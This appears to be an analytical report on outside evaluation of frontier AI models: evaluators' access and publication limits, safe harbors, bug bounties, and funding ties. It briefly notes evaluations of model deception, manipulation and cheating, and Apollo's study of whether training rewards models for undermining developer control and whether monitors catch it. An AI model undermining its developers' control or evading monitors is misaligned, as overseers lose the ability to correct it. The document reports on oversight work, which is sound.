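Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the clearest published account of an evaluator's terms. It describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They may ask for more access during the work and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

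It also can't publish results about internal-only models. That is a serious gap, because the Hugging Face incident began with internal use. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of OpenAI, so the public might never learn of a warning about an unreleased model, even if the warning reached the people able to stop the model.

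Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens in internal use, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes an unusual condition under which Apollo can't publish something it learned from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

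The rule protects OpenAI from reports based on gossip. But if no log survives, an employee's warning, for example that a monitor was switched off for a week, may never reach the public.

Critics found the access too narrow. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

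An employee might well hesitate to raise a problem under that rule. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in October OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been involved in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to speak up. OpenAI defended it as a response to a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Whoever is right, the firings make work harder for assessors who depend on candid interviews.

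The new terms are nonetheless looser than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers, who had to get written approval before publishing anything. All results from unreleased models were confidential, and in one extract so were the terms of the agreement. Apollo and Transluce can tell readers what they are forbidden to disclose, which a tester bound by that clause could not have done.

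### What civilians lack

Civilian evaluators' most obvious shortage is money for computing. Open-weight models are free to download, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them requires at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A university can rent that many for an afternoon, but retraining such a model to find out how dangerous it could become takes far more computing.

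OpenAI ran into this problem with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. It retrained the model to test whether criminals could make it dangerous in biology or hacking. OpenAI concluded that few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment, so it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. Their comments changed how OpenAI did the retraining, but nobody outside the company repeated the experiment.

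Civilian evaluators also rarely know what intelligence agencies know about attackers. Tech Against Terrorism partly makes up for this by keeping its own records of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. Such cases become public late, usually after an arrest, whereas an intelligence agency may learn of a group's plan to use a chatbot for a particular purpose while the group is still trying, and can write a test for it straight away. The gap in knowledge is almost total on nuclear weapons, where the right answers are secret.

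Nonprofit evaluators also have difficulty providing a secure place to work on models. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of computing credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Such incidents still give a developer reason to prefer that a small nonprofit's staff work on an unreleased model at the developer's offices, where the developer also controls what they see.

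### Safe harbors and flaw reports

Civilian researchers also lack the intelligence exemptions in the hacking and copyright statutes, and developers' terms restrict jailbreaking without permission. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbor, is not to suspend their accounts for such testing.

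The second promise is harder to keep, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher as easily as the testers at Tech Against Terrorism did. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that developers let trusted bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, which would also keep companies from admitting only researchers they favor. They also wanted a fair appeal for anyone who lost an account.

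In 2025 Longpre and another group of researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which covers what should happen after someone finds a flaw in a model. It proposes a standard report form, with details such as the model version and the steps to reproduce the flaw. It recommends that developers accept reports on a broad range of flaws, including harmful or biased answers as well as security holes, and protect the people who send them. It also calls for a shared system to pass each report on to every company it affects. Without one, someone who finds a flaw common to several companies' models may have to contact each company separately and fill out a different form each time.

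Developers have adopted parts of this, mostly through bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Anthropic opened an invitation-only program in August 2024 that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated its biology safeguards. Applicants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, so OpenAI got useful information from researchers who were not free to publish it. Google's AI bounty of October 2025 covers attacks such as stealing a user's data but excludes most jailbreaks.

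No major developer is known to have adopted the whole proposal. OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is close to the opposite of a safe harbor. A bounty for biological jailbreaks does little for a researcher studying whether a chatbot treats job applicants fairly. None of these programs helps American researchers study Chinese models, though they can download the weights.

Evaluators have begun to set their own rules. Transluce will describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions for outside testing. Such a standard can't force a developer to grant access, but it lets readers compare two reports and see which evaluator worked under more restrictions.

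### Who pays the evaluators and where they worked before

Evaluators who work inside a company depend on that company to invite them back. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report but used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyze data. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies computing, devices and desks, and approves which staff may come. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered payment to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the result. A company could still deny a second contract to an assessor that publishes a harsh report, without giving a reason.

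*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Since December 2025 it has had a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients, so a bad safety report could cost Accenture sales.

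METR is clearly more independent than Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) still concludes unequivocally that it is not a meaningful check, because METR is too small, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and its staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges notes that the rules for financial auditors would treat many such relationships as conflicts of interest.

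The objection to evaluators' ties with AI companies is fair, but a strict ban would exclude many of the few people who know how to test the strongest models, because they learned at the companies that build them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Evaluation organizations could still hire former employees under a rule that kept them from assessing their old company for a year or two. OpenAI evidently sees the issue too, since its November announcement includes a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

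Evaluators and developers also have less visible financial ties. A small number of donors worried about catastrophic risk supply much of the philanthropic funding for AI safety, and some have financial interests in the developers. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, is also a major donor to AI safety nonprofits. Goodfire has a different problem, because Anthropic bought a small stake in it in 2025 and it now assesses Anthropic's main competitor. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

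Donors' priorities can also shape which dangers evaluators measure. Tech Against Terrorism complains that funding goes to speculative catastrophes while fraud, radicalization and help for terrorists go almost unmeasured. It has an interest in making that argument because it recommends public benchmarks built by specialists like itself, and its executive director also runs an AI company. But it published enough about how it designed its evaluation for readers to discount the headline figure, whereas the Pentagon did not publish that much about its 800 findings.
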